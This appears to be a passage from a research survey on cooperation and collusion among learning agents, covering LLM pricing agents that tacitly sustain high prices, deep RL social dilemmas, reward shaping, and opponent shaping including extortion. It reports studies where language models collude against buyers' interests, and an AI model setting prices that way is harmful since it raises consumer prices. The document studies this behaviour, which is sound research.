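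One possible reason for the high prices is that the models were trying to avoid price wars. Of the 239 sentences in their notes that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such notes affect prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the runs to an early round and replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Across 3,024 trials, this raised the next price by an average of 0.039, about 5% of the monopoly markup over cost, compared with the original run. Sentences recommending undercutting lowered it by 0.038. The notes therefore influence prices, but the effect is small, and the researchers measured it for only one round at a time. The experiment also doesn't show that a price cut would have started a price war.

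The size of the effect depends on the model. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, again with 21 runs per version. With the first version of the instructions, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the second, only 29% ended above the competitive price, and the average price was below it. Fish and colleagues report that their findings also hold for the much newer GPT-5.2.

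### Unequal patience and unequal information

The sellers in these experiments were nearly identical, which real competitors seldom are. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, first worked out in theory how differences between sellers should matter. Suppose that both sellers use grim trigger and can choose only the collusive or the competitive price. Write D for the profit from undercutting, C for the profit from colluding and N for the competitive profit. Collusion is stable if each seller's discount factor is at least

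(D − C) / (D − N)

With the profits in the table above, this threshold is about 0.21. (It rises to about 0.39 if the undercutter can pick its best price.) If the rival notices a price cut only with probability ρ, the threshold becomes

(D − C) / [ D − C + ρ(C − N) ]

If a price cut has a one-in-four chance of being noticed, a seller needs a discount factor of about 0.52 to prefer keeping its price high. A seller therefore has more reason to undercut a rival that can't see its prices.

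Keppo and colleagues tested these predictions with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an openly available reasoning model. They set each seller's patience by stating a discount factor in its instructions. They ran each pairing ten times, stopping a run once the sellers' prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds. Two patient sellers, with a discount factor of 0.95, reached an average price of 1.80. Two sellers with a discount factor of 0, which gives future rounds no weight, ended at 1.47, the competitive price.

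A patient seller paired with an impatient one averaged 1.62. In theory, one impatient seller is enough to bring prices down to the competitive level, but here nearly half of the increase remained. Prices moved in the predicted direction, but the models did not behave like the players in the theory.

In another test, both sellers were patient but only one could see the other's past prices. The average price fell from 1.80 to 1.58. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the seller that couldn't see its rival's past prices held its own price at 1.60. The other seller raised its price, got no response, and eventually settled at 1.55 to take some of its rival's customers.

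The price history matters so much because it is the only information the sellers share during play. Their sales figures, profits and notes are private. Fish and colleagues also used a service that kept the models' queries out of later training. In the first section's terms, the price history is an outside record, not context that only the pair holds. Two copies of one model may also read it similarly because they have the same weights.

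The form in which sellers receive the record may matter too. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, used a harsher market in which the products are identical and the cheaper seller gets every customer, so the competitive price is close to cost. Language models that read the raw price history and set a new price every round could still keep prices high. Models that received summaries of their own profits and periodically updated a set of price probabilities moved towards the competitive price when they played against copies of themselves. The two set-ups differed in several ways, so the comparison does not show that the price history caused the difference in prices.

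### Markets that mix different algorithms

Identical algorithms might find it easier to collude because each responds as the other would. To test this, Keppo and colleagues first trained Q-learners against each other and then paired one with a patient language model. The price in the final round averaged 1.51 when the Q-learner no longer updated its estimates and 1.58 when it kept learning. None of the 20 runs settled within 1,000 rounds. The language model's explanations often included keeping prices stable to encourage cooperation, but the Q-learner kept jumping between prices.

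This problem did not occur with two language models of different sizes. The 32-billion-parameter model and its 14-billion-parameter version reached an average of 1.78, almost as high as two copies of the larger model, but took more than twice as long. The larger model kept its price fairly steady while the smaller one tried different ones and eventually settled close to the larger model's price.

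Lee mixed models from four companies in a market with four sellers, where the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The models were Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek's Flash model, all cheap versions with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. Lee tested eleven combinations, each in 20 runs of 200 rounds. The table gives average prices and profit gains over the last 50 rounds for eight of the combinations. Where two models were paired, each ran two of the four sellers.

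| Sellers | Average price | Profit gain | Runs that settled, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 |
| All Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 |
| All DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 |
| All GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 14 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 16 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 5 |

Mixing models did not reduce collusion in general, and the highest profit gain came from a mixed market. Lee explains this by where prices started and where they settled. In the first round, every Gemini seller charged 3.00 and every Claude seller charged 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds, after which both models almost stopped changing them. Markets with Gemini tended to start and settle at higher prices. The evidence for individual combinations is weak. After a correction for testing seven combinations,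 only the drop in profit gain in the market with one seller of each model remained significant, and only on one of Lee's two tests.

The GPT markets show why the profit gain is useful. Their average price was the highest, but many customers had stopped buying, so the sellers earned less than they would have under competition. GPT sellers also kept other models from settling. Only 11 of the 100 runs that included them settled, compared with 102 of the 120 runs without them.

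The seller that keeps prices high may not benefit most. When Gemini and DeepSeek sellers shared a market, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers charged 1.79. DeepSeek's slightly lower price attracted customers from Gemini, and its profit gain was 0.87, compared with Gemini's 0.59.

Mixed pairs can collude in other kinds of market too. In *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), pairs of language models chose how much of several goods to produce. According to Lee's summary, pairs from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. Without any rules, half of the runs ended in severe collusion. A written ban did not reliably improve this, but when a separate program monitored the market and imposed penalties, the share of runs ending in severe collusion fell to 5.6%.

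### More than two sellers

Collusion should become harder with more sellers, since a seller that undercuts the others can take customers from several rivals at once. In the two-seller market, a seller that undercuts the monopoly price can raise its profit for that round by at most 22%, from 0.34 to 0.41. Lee calculates that with four sellers, cutting the price to 1.50 raises the seller's profit for that round by about 70%, from 0.20 to 0.34.

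Keppo and colleagues tested this with two to five copies of their patient model, again with ten runs each. They compared every result with the competitive price for two sellers, although the competitive price falls as more sellers join. The table instead uses benchmarks calculated from the demand formula for each number of sellers.

| Sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Average price reached | Above competitive price |
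|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.93 | 1.80 | 22% |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 15% |

Three sellers reached the full monopoly price, so adding a seller does not always weaken collusion. With more than three, prices fell and took longer to settle. Two sellers needed about 195 rounds on average, four needed 542, and five never settled within 1,000. Keppo and colleagues put the five sellers only 3% above the competitive level and conclude that collusion failed to emerge. The five sellers did fail to agree on a price, but their average price of 1.51 was 15% above the competitive level for five sellers, even though that average includes only the lowest price in each run's final round.

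### Punishment, or a by-product of learning

Researchers disagree about whether prices stay high because sellers have learned to punish price cuts and therefore avoid making them, or because sellers have never properly learned how profitable a price cut would be. Lee's review of the dispute cites Abada and Lambin (2023) and den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), who showed that too little exploration can produce outcomes that look like collusion. The memoryless learners in the previous section kept cooperating for a similar reason. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) trace high prices to the structure of the learning rule. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2024) found that the outcome depends on whether a learner also updates its estimates for prices it did not charge.

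If prices stay high because the algorithms explore poorly, a seller that understands the market could profit from undercutting, and better learning algorithms might restore competition on their own. Better algorithms would not restore it if prices stay high because sellers punish undercutting.

The response to a price cut can help distinguish real collusion from poor exploration. Calvano and colleagues found that a rival Q-learner answered a cut with low prices for a while, as punishment, and then gradually returned to high ones. This is the strongest evidence that Q-learners can learn real collusive strategies, because poor exploration alone would not explain this pattern.

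Another test uses learners that keep no record of their rival's prices. Bichler and colleagues paired seven standard learning algorithms with one another and with themselves in their market for identical products. After ten million rounds, 20 of the 21 pairings without an algorithm called UCB had reached competitive prices. UCB estimates the profit from each price using only its own past profits, adds a bonus for prices it has seldom tried, and picks the price with the highest total. Two copies of UCB kept prices near the upper limit, at 0.93 on a scale where 0 is cost and 1 is that limit. Punishing observed price cuts cannot explain this. A likely explanation is that the two copies try the same prices at nearly the same time, so each rarely gets data on what it would earn by undercutting the other.

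The evidence that the threat of retaliation keeps prices high among language models is mixed. In the patience experiment, sellers told to ignore the future went straight to the competitive price. Prices also fell when one seller couldn't see the other's. Both results suggest that the threat matters, but an instruction to care only about the current round may also change how a model approaches the whole task, so neither proves that sellers were avoiding retaliation.

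The sellers' reactions to actual price cuts look too weak to deter undercutting. Fish and colleagues found that, with the first version of the sellers' instructions, a seller's next price was about 1 cent lower on average when its rival's price had been 10 cents lower, and this reaction roughly halved each round. By a rough calculation for the two-seller market, a seller that undercuts once from the monopoly price gains about 0.07 and then loses only about 0.02 to such a reaction. The reaction was even weaker with the second version. But these are averages over ordinary price changes, and a large, sudden cut might provoke a stronger response.

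Lee's results support the same conclusion. When a rival undercut them after the first 30 rounds, Gemini sellers lowered their own prices in the next round only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers 18% of the time. This allowed DeepSeek sellers to keep charging slightly less. Prices stayed high in these markets mainly because most sellers had stopped changing them.

Some prices were so high that they reduced the sellers' own profits. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, the price stayed at 3.00, where each seller earned less than half of the competitive profit. The models' notes described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. Keppo and colleagues also ran five games between patient copies of GPT-5-mini, in which prices averaged 2.31, 57% above the competitive price. If both sellers charge that much, their profit gain is only about 0.14. Both would have earned more at a lower price, so collusion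 for profit poorly explains why they kept prices that high.

A more direct test for language models would be to force one seller in a settled market to cut its price sharply, then add up its profits over the following rounds. Fish and colleagues changed the sellers' notes rather than their prices, and Lee counted only the price cuts that sellers made on their own.

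## Agents in simulated worlds: Pong, apple gathering and pack hunting

In the prisoner's dilemma an agent cooperates by picking one of two moves, and in the pricing game by setting a high price. In a video game, any single move, such as walking towards an apple or moving a paddle up, can be part of either cooperating or competing. The agent therefore has to learn from what it sees both whether to cooperate and how.

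An agent that sees a screen can't use a table like the Q-learners above, because it would almost never see exactly the same image twice. A deep Q-network replaces the table with a neural network that takes the image as input and outputs one estimate for each action. Training moves these estimates towards the same target as the Q-learning update does.

### Pong with an adjustable reward

In *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015) gave each of the two paddles in Pong its own deep Q-network. The networks learned independently, and each saw the whole screen. A player that let the ball past always lost 1. The player that scored received ρ, which the researchers set to nine values from 1 to −1. At ρ = 1 the game is ordinary Pong, where one player's gain is the other's loss. At ρ = −1 both players lose 1 whoever misses, so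 they share an interest in keeping the ball in play.

The networks trained for 12.5 million steps at each value and then played ten test games. The table gives the averages for six of the nine values.

| ρ | Paddle hits per point | Wall bounces per paddle hit | Frames before serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 | 0.87 | 114 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 0.64 | 148 |
| 0 | 4.3 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.5 | 6.2 | 0.38 | 433 |
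| −0.75 | 409.5 | 0.02 | 592 |
| −1 | 654.7 | 0.01 | 393 |

Play shifted abruptly from competition to cooperation. Rallies got shorter as ρ fell to 0, recovered a little, and then became about 66 times longer between −0.5 and −0.75. In the long rallies, both paddles moved to the top edge of the screen and passed the ball straight across. A random move can shift a paddle at the edge in only one direction, so random moves do less harm there. The agents also stopped serving once scoring no longer earned anything. Random moves alone restart the game after about 400 frames, and restarts took roughly that long whenever ρ was 0 or less.

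The average of 654.7 has a standard deviation of 543 because some rallies went on almost indefinitely and others ended early. All ten games at each value used the same pair of trained networks, so the spread doesn't show how much the results would differ with a fresh training run.

The published version, *Multiagent cooperation and competition with deep reinforcement learning* (2017), explains why slightly negative values of ρ did not produce long rallies. An endless rally is the best outcome for both players whenever ρ is below 0. But if they aren't skilled enough to keep the ball in play, one of them will soon miss, and at ρ = −0.5 it is better to lose 0.5 by scoring than 1 by conceding. At ρ = −0.75, scoring is better than conceding by only 0.25.

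### Social dilemmas made of whole policies

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, extended the idea of a social dilemma to games like these. In such a game the players' moves change the state of a world that each player may see only in part. The researchers choose one set of policies that count as cooperation and a separate set that count as defection, let policies from the two sets play each other, and record the long-run payoffs. Two cooperators each earn R and two defectors each earn P. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns T and the cooperator earns S. The game is a sequential social dilemma if, from at least one starting state,

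R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and either T > R or P > S

If T > R, an agent may defect out of greed, because exploiting a cooperator brings a higher reward than cooperating with it. If P > S, it may defect out of fear of being exploited. The prisoner's dilemma involves both motives. Fear alone is enough for Stag Hunt to count as a dilemma here, although nobody in that game gains by defecting against a cooperator.

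Researchers still have to decide which policies count as cooperative. Leibo and colleagues measure one behaviour, such as how often an agent attacks, and set two thresholds. A policy that falls between them is classed as neither cooperative nor defecting.

The definition also helps explain the Pong results. Suppose a policy of keeping the ball in play counts as cooperation and a policy of trying to score counts as defection. Two cooperators who never miss earn 0, and two equally good competitors average (ρ − 1)/2 per point. At ρ = 0.5, a competitor gains 0.5 against a cooperator, who loses 1, while two competitors lose 0.25 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the agents competed. For ρ between −1 and 0, scoring against a cooperator earns a negative reward, so only fear remains and the game is a Stag Hunt. The agents still competed in this range until ρ fell to −0.75. The long rallies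 therefore appeared only where the rewards removed greed and most or all of the fear.

### Gathering and Wolfpack

Leibo and colleagues tested their definition on two games set in small grid worlds, again with one deep Q-network per player. In Gathering, two players collect apples worth 1 point each, and every apple grows back after a fixed delay. A player can also fire a beam straight ahead, and a rival hit twice disappears for a set time. Hitting a rival earns nothing directly, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself for a while.

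The researchers varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a player stayed away after being hit, and trained the agents for 40 million steps. Agents learned to fire more often when apples were scarce or absences were long. These differences appeared early in training, and when the firing rate changed later, it almost always rose.

To find the payoffs, the researchers had peaceful policies from the plentiful worlds and aggressive ones from the scarce worlds play each other. Most of the resulting social dilemmas were prisoner's dilemmas. Two aggressive players tend to take turns removing each other, which gives each some time alone with the apples. A peaceful player facing an aggressive one never gets that time, so it would do better to be aggressive too.

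In Wolfpack, two players are wolves that chase a prey. When one wolf touches it, every wolf within a certain radius receives a reward, which is larger if both are close. Leibo and colleagues found that increasing either the bonus for joint captures or the radius led to more wolves per capture. The result for the radius is harder to interpret, since a larger radius also includes more partners who just happen to be nearby. Some pairs learned to meet first and then hunt together. In others, a wolf found the prey and waited for its partner before touching it.

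Larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain this by how hard each behaviour is to learn, since a larger network can learn harder behaviour. In Gathering, hitting a moving rival with a beam takes skill, while collecting apples peacefully hardly depends on the rival. In Wolfpack, hunting together is harder than hunting alone because it needs coordination. They compared only two network sizes and did not measure difficulty separately, so the explanation is plausible but untested. A table of payoffs could not have suggested it, because both games can have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma.

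In both games, more patient agents, those that valued future rewards more, cooperated less, although patience supports cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In Gathering, firing the beam takes time now and brings a benefit only later, when the rival is gone, so more patient agents were more aggressive. The effect of patience evidently depends on whether the benefit of defecting comes early or late.

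### Unequal rewards and payments between agents

Researchers have tried to get self-interested learners out of such dilemmas by changing the rewards they learn from. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, borrowed a model from behavioural economics in which an agent loses some reward when others earn more or less than it does. Other methods let agents reward or penalise each other. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, give formulas for how such methods change the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma. The table applies three of these formulas to the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 from the first section, and shows what one agent then receives.

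| | Both cooperate | Only the other defects | Only it defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original game** | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| **Dislike of inequality (half of any gap)** | 3 | −2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| **Fixed token worth 1** | 5 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| **Payment of the difference** | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 |

Dislike of inequality removes the greed, because exploiting a cooperator now brings 2.5 instead of 5, but it increases the fear, because an exploited agent also suffers from being behind. The result is a Stag Hunt, where mutual defection is still an equilibrium. The greed disappears only if the agent loses more than (T − R)/(T − S) of any lead, which is 0.4 here. In Altmann and colleagues' own experiments, inequity-averse agents failed to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. But those agents lost only 0.05 of any lead, in a game where the threshold is a third, so their failure is weak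 evidence against the idea.

With the fixed token, two cooperators each gain 2, and a defector loses 1 to the agent it exploits. Cooperation is then at least as good as defection whatever the other agent does. However, the token has to scale with the game's payoffs. If every payoff in the original game were ten times larger and the token stayed at 1, an exploiter would get 49 and two cooperators would get 32 each, so the dilemma would return.

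Altmann and colleagues' method, DRIVE, avoids this by making the transfer between agents depend on their rewards. An agent that did at least as well as it predicted reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the reported one. Suppose a defector reports 5 to an agent that has averaged 0. The reply is −5, which takes the defector down to 0 and gives the exploited agent 5. Two agents with equal rewards transfer nothing.

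In 20 runs for each setting, DRIVE kept agents cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma and in larger grid games while the researchers rescaled the rewards during training. Cooperation with the fixed token broke down in most of these tests, although the token worked about as well as DRIVE when rewards stayed the same. DRIVE relies on honest reports, though. A false reply can cause an agent that did nothing wrong to be fined, and if all agents stop replying, the original dilemma returns.

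### Reciprocity without a defect button

A reciprocating agent makes its behaviour depend on the other agent's, as tit-for-tat does, without changing the rewards. In a simulated world, copying the last move is not enough, so the agent needs one learned policy for cooperating, another for retaliating, and a way to judge whether the other agent is cooperating.

Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, built such an agent for two-player games. It never sees the other player's rewards, and *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) pursues cooperation under the same restriction. Morri and colleagues' method has four parts.

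The agent first learns to predict how its partner will respond to each move the agent might make. One neural network summarizes recent play, and a second predicts the partner's move from that summary, the current state and the move the agent is considering.

Next, the agent estimates its partner's interests by imagining that the two have changed places. Its own Q-function gives the value of a situation s in which it plays a and the partner plays b. The cooperative version adds a second term:

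Q_C(s, a, b) = Q(s, a, b) + w Q(s, b′, a)

Here b′ is the predicted response to a, so Q(s, b′, a) is what the agent would get if it and its partner swapped moves. The weight w sets how much this value counts. With w = 1, a correct prediction and the single-round payoffs from the table above, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3 + 3 = 6, while defecting is worth 5 + 0 = 5. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 0 + 5 = 5 and defecting 1 + 1 = 2. An agent with these values always cooperates, so any partner can exploit it by defecting.

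To retaliate, the agent learns a policy from the same formula with a minus sign in front of w. Exploiting a cooperator is then worth 5 − 0 = 5, and being exploited is worth 0 − 5 = −5. This policy is hostile and not merely selfish, because the agent is rewarded for its partner's losses.

Finally, the agent keeps a running total of how far its partner's moves fall short of cooperation. At each step it compares the value of the partner's actual move with the value it would expect if the partner followed the agent's own cooperative policy. It adds the shortfall to the total, which never drops below zero. When the total passes a threshold, the agent retaliates for a fixed number of steps, then resets the total and cooperates again.

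Morri and colleagues tested these agents against PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that maximizes only its own reward. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn a joint reward of 6 per round. Two PPO agents ended up defecting against each other, for a joint reward of 2. An agent with only the cooperative policy earned 0.7 while its PPO opponent earned 3.7. With switching, the joint reward rose to 5.99, even when the agent had to learn both policies while playing. In the Traveler's Dilemma, where each player names a number and gains by naming a slightly lower one than the other player, the joint reward rose from 14 to 16.8 out of 20, or to 19.3 if the agent had learned its policies beforehand.

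The evidence from a spatial game is weaker. CleanUp-Lite is a small world where apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, cleaning earns no reward, and each player can briefly disable the other. Two PPO agents reached a joint reward of 14. A PPO agent paired with the switching agent reached 16, and one paired with the purely cooperative agent reached 18. These are averages over five runs with spreads of 2 to 5, so the ranges overlap. Switching may help less here because there is no clear way to retaliate. The switching agent learned to disable its partner, but this also stopped the partner from cleaning.

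Two limits apply to all of these results. Changing places makes sense only if both players have the same possible moves and similar interests, though the method still worked when the players' payoffs differed in size. Morri and colleagues also say the method needs no access to the partner's policy, but the formula they use to train the agent averages over that policy.

### Altruistic preferences and learned incentives

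An agent that can see its partner's rewards has no need to change places in imagination. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, a study that dates back to a 2022 conference, have each agent maximise a mixture of its own future rewards and its partner's. In the full-sized version of the cleaning game, Cleanup, the mixture was

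[ 0.3 × own^0.2 + 0.7 × other's^0.2 ]^5

The weights make the agent altruistic, and the exponent penalizes inequality. The mixture is worth 5 if each agent earns 5, but at most 1.7 if one earns 10 and the other nothing.

With these preferences, both agents cleaned regularly in nine of ten training runs. Inequity-averse agents did so in two, and selfish agents in none. When Wei and colleagues varied the two preferences separately, more altruism increased total cleaning up to a point, while more concern for fairness spread the work more evenly without increasing it. Their tests of the cleaning game used only two agents, and they chose the weights by trying different values on the same game.

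In *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) derive the reward from examples. They record agents harvesting apples that can run out, with and without a disruption. They score each recording on how much the agents ate, how many apples remained, how equal the shares were and how long agents went hungry. An algorithm searches for a reward function that gives higher totals to better-scoring recordings, and new agents train on it. A mixture of this learned reward and the ordinary individual one sustained the group and made the apples less likely to run out. The researchers don't have to write the reward by hand, but they still decide what a good outcome is when they choose the four measures.

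The three methods need different information. Morri and colleagues' agent has to see its partner's moves, Wei and colleagues' agents have to see everyone's rewards, and the learned reward requires an outsider who can score the whole group. No experiment here compares the three on the same game, so the results don't show which works best.

### Whether a changed reward assumes the cooperation

When researchers reward an agent for its partner's success, we should expect it to help its partner. The reward changes the game so that a selfish learner does best by cooperating. In the bottom row of the payoff table, cooperation earns more whatever the other agent does. Altmann and colleagues accept this point and call it standard practice in reward design. Morri and colleagues raise a version of it when they write that access to others' rewards implicitly adds cooperation to the setting.

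One reply is that the objection applies to explanation and not to engineering. Someone who builds a group of robots can choose their rewards freely and only needs to know which ones work. That isn't obvious in advance, because a cooperative reward doesn't give agents the skill or coordination they need to cooperate. Wei and colleagues also trained agents that each received the average of both rewards, so their interests didn't conflict. In all ten runs, one agent cleaned and the other never did, and together they earned about 40% less than the agents with mixed preferences. In Pong at ρ = −0.5, agents also failed to learn an endless rally, even though it was their best outcome.

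The objection is stronger when the question is why self-interested agents would cooperate, because then the altruism itself needs explaining. Unconditional altruism can do very badly among selfish learners, as it did for the agent that earned 0.7 against PPO's 3.7. Morri and colleagues say they do not modify rewards, but their agent adds its partner's estimated value to its own, which has much the same effect. So when two copies of the agent cooperate, the cooperation is largely built in.

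Most of this criticism doesn't apply to their result with the switching agent and PPO, because nobody changed PPO's reward. PPO learned to cooperate because its partner's retaliation made defection less rewarding than cooperation, and the partner didn't try to model how PPO learns. The switching agent gained as well. A joint reward of 5.99 out of 6 is possible only if the two cooperate almost all the time, so each received about 3 a round, compared with 1 under mutual defection. An owner who cared only about the switching agent's reward would still have a reason to use it.

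## Agents that anticipate each other's learning

The retaliating agent in the last section got PPO to cooperate without any model of how PPO learns. Other researchers build such a model into their agents, so that each chooses its actions partly for what the other agent will learn from them. They call this opponent shaping.

### Looking one step ahead

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known method, LOLA. Its agents play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each with a policy made of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. θ¹ and θ² denote the two agents' probabilities, and V¹ and V² their expected discounted rewards. If agent 1 is an independent learner, often called a naive learner in this literature, it calculates how V¹ changes with θ¹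 while treating θ² as fixed, then adjusts θ¹ by a small step in the direction that raises V¹.

A LOLA agent instead estimates what it will earn after the opponent has taken its next learning step. It assumes that the opponent is an independent learner, which gives this update:

θ¹ ← θ¹ + δ ∇₁V¹ + δη (∇₂V¹)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V²

∇₁ and ∇₂ are rates of change with respect to θ¹ and θ². The agent's step size is δ, and η is the learning rate it assumes for the opponent. The term δ∇₁V¹ is the step an independent learner would take. In the added term, ∇₂V¹ measures how much the agent would gain from each change in the opponent's policy, and ∇₁∇₂V² measures how the agent's policy alters the direction in which the opponent learns. Their product shows how the agent should change its policy so that the opponent's next step benefits the agent.

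A simplified example is the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, where each agent's strategy is a single number. Agent 2 cooperates with probability q in every round. Agent 1 cooperates with probability r if agent 2 cooperated in the last round, and otherwise defects. Over many rounds, agent 1 earns an average of q(2 − r) per round and agent 2 earns q(2r − 1).

Returning cooperation lowers agent 1's payoff, so an independent learner lowers r. But agent 2 gains from cooperating only if r is above one half, and the higher r is, the faster it learns to cooperate. Suppose q = 0.2, r = 0.5 and η = 0.1. The ordinary term is −0.2 (leaving out δ, which multiplies both terms). Each unit of cooperation from agent 2 raises agent 1's payoff by 2 − r = 1.5, and each unit of r raises agent 2's incentive to cooperate by 2, so the added term is 0.1 × 1.5 × 2 = 0.3. The sum is positive, so the LOLA agent raises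 r. At q = 0.9 the ordinary term is −0.9, which outweighs the added term, so the agent lowers r.

Adding 2 to each of Foerster and colleagues' payoffs gives the payoffs of this donation game. Win-stay, lose-shift is never stable with these payoffs, so agents can't use it to sustain cooperation. The table gives the average reward per round for the agent named on the left, on the scale where mutual cooperation earns 1 and mutual defection earns 0.

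| | Other is an independent learner | Other uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| **Independent learner** | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| **LOLA** | 0.72 | 0.96 |

An agent earns more with LOLA whichever method the other agent uses. It gained nothing more by assuming that its opponent was using LOLA, since an agent that did so earned only 0.83 against a LOLA agent. Foerster and colleagues found that two LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat with a probability of 81% when they could calculate the rates of change exactly, and 66% when they had to estimate them from play.

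LOLA also worked in a small grid world called the Coin Game. A red and a blue player each earn 1 point for any coin they pick up, but when one takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses 2 points. Independent learners took every coin they could reach. About 80% of the coins LOLA agents took were their own colour when they could read the other player's parameters, and about 60% when they had to infer the parameters from its behaviour. Chance would give 50%, so LOLA lost much of its benefit when agents had to infer the parameters.

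### What LOLA assumes

When two LOLA agents interact, each wrongly treats the other as an independent learner. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to steer the other but doesn't account for being steered itself. LOLA agents can also move away from an otherwise stable outcome. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) fixes part of this by restoring a term that Foerster and colleagues had dropped from the update. Such fixes make learning steadier, but the agent still needs a formula for how its opponent learns.

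Later methods avoid the formula by changing the timing. The opponent updates its policy after every episode, while the shaping agent updates only after a long series of episodes and tries to maximise its reward over the whole series. If generous play in the second episode makes the opponent more cooperative in the tenth, the total reward reflects this, and the shaping agent can learn the connection through ordinary reinforcement learning. However, the experimenter has to decide beforehand which agents learn quickly and which learn slowly, and competitors who train their own agents have no reason to follow that decision.

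### Extortion

An agent that can steer an opponent's learning may steer it towards an unfair outcome. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) showed that a player in the repeated game can claim an unfair share with a zero-determinant strategy. Such a strategy is memory-one, meaning that each move depends only on the previous round, and it forces a fixed linear relation between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the opponent does. With an extortionate strategy, the player's gain over mutual defection is χ times the opponent's, where χ is greater than 1.

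For χ = 3 in the donation game above, one such strategy cooperates with probability 5/7 if the opponent cooperated in the previous round, and always defects if the opponent defected. This is agent 1's policy from the simplified game, with r = 5/7.

| Opponent cooperates | Extortioner earns per round | Opponent earns per round |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 1.29 | 0.43 |
| Half the time | 0.64 | 0.21 |
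| Never | 0 | 0 |

The timing of the opponent's cooperation doesn't matter, because the extortioner ends up cooperating in five sevenths as many rounds as the opponent does, and average scores in the donation game depend only on how often each player cooperates. The opponent does best by cooperating every time, although it then scores less than half of what it would under mutual cooperation, while the extortioner scores more. For strategies of this form, an extortioner that cooperates r times as often as its opponent scores χ = (2 − r)/(2r − 1) times as much. At r = 1 the strategy is tit-for-tat and the scores are equal, while at r = 0.6 the extortioner scores seven times as much. When r is one half or less, the opponent no longer gains anything by cooperating.

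People also give in to extortion under some conditions. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments in which volunteers played against computer programs that used extortionate or generous strategies. When the games were long enough and the volunteers knew they were facing a program, the extortionate programs earned more than the generous ones. More than half of the extortionate programs had a higher average payoff than they would have had under mutual cooperation.

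Extortion works badly when both players use it. With r = 5/7, each cooperates five sevenths as often as the other did in the previous round, so cooperation dies out. *The Art of War* cites a finding by Adami and Hintze that zero-determinant strategies are mostly unstable in evolving populations, but can succeed if players recognise opponents who use the same strategy and treat them differently. Extortion therefore seems unlikely to produce cooperation unless the extortioners keep learning.

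### From extortion to cooperation

In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024), Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues propose that continued learning turns extortion into cooperation. They used the same donation game and policies of five probabilities, and calculated every learning step exactly. Their learning-aware agents maximise reward over a series of the opponent's updates.

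These agents learned to extort when trained against independent learners, even if the agents started out always defecting. Press and Dyson's formula for extortion fit the learned policies well but not random ones.

Meulemans and colleagues then let two extortioners train against each other, and both became cooperative. The simplified game shows how this can happen. Suppose both players cooperate in the first round, and from then on each returns the other's cooperation with probability 5/7. With a discount factor of 0.9, each earns a total of 2.8. If one of them raises its probability to 1, its own total rises to about 3.3, because the partner returns enough of the extra cooperation to outweigh what the player loses by giving it. The partner's total rises more, to about 5.1, but a selfish learner still makes the change. If both players make it, each earns 10.

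This works only if the partner returns cooperation often enough. At a discount factor of 0.9, the threshold is a probability of about 0.56, and below it each player does better by returning cooperation less often. Two players that start near constant defection therefore stay there, however far-sighted they are. Independent learners can move an agent past this threshold, because they learn to cooperate only with an agent that returns more than half of their cooperation.

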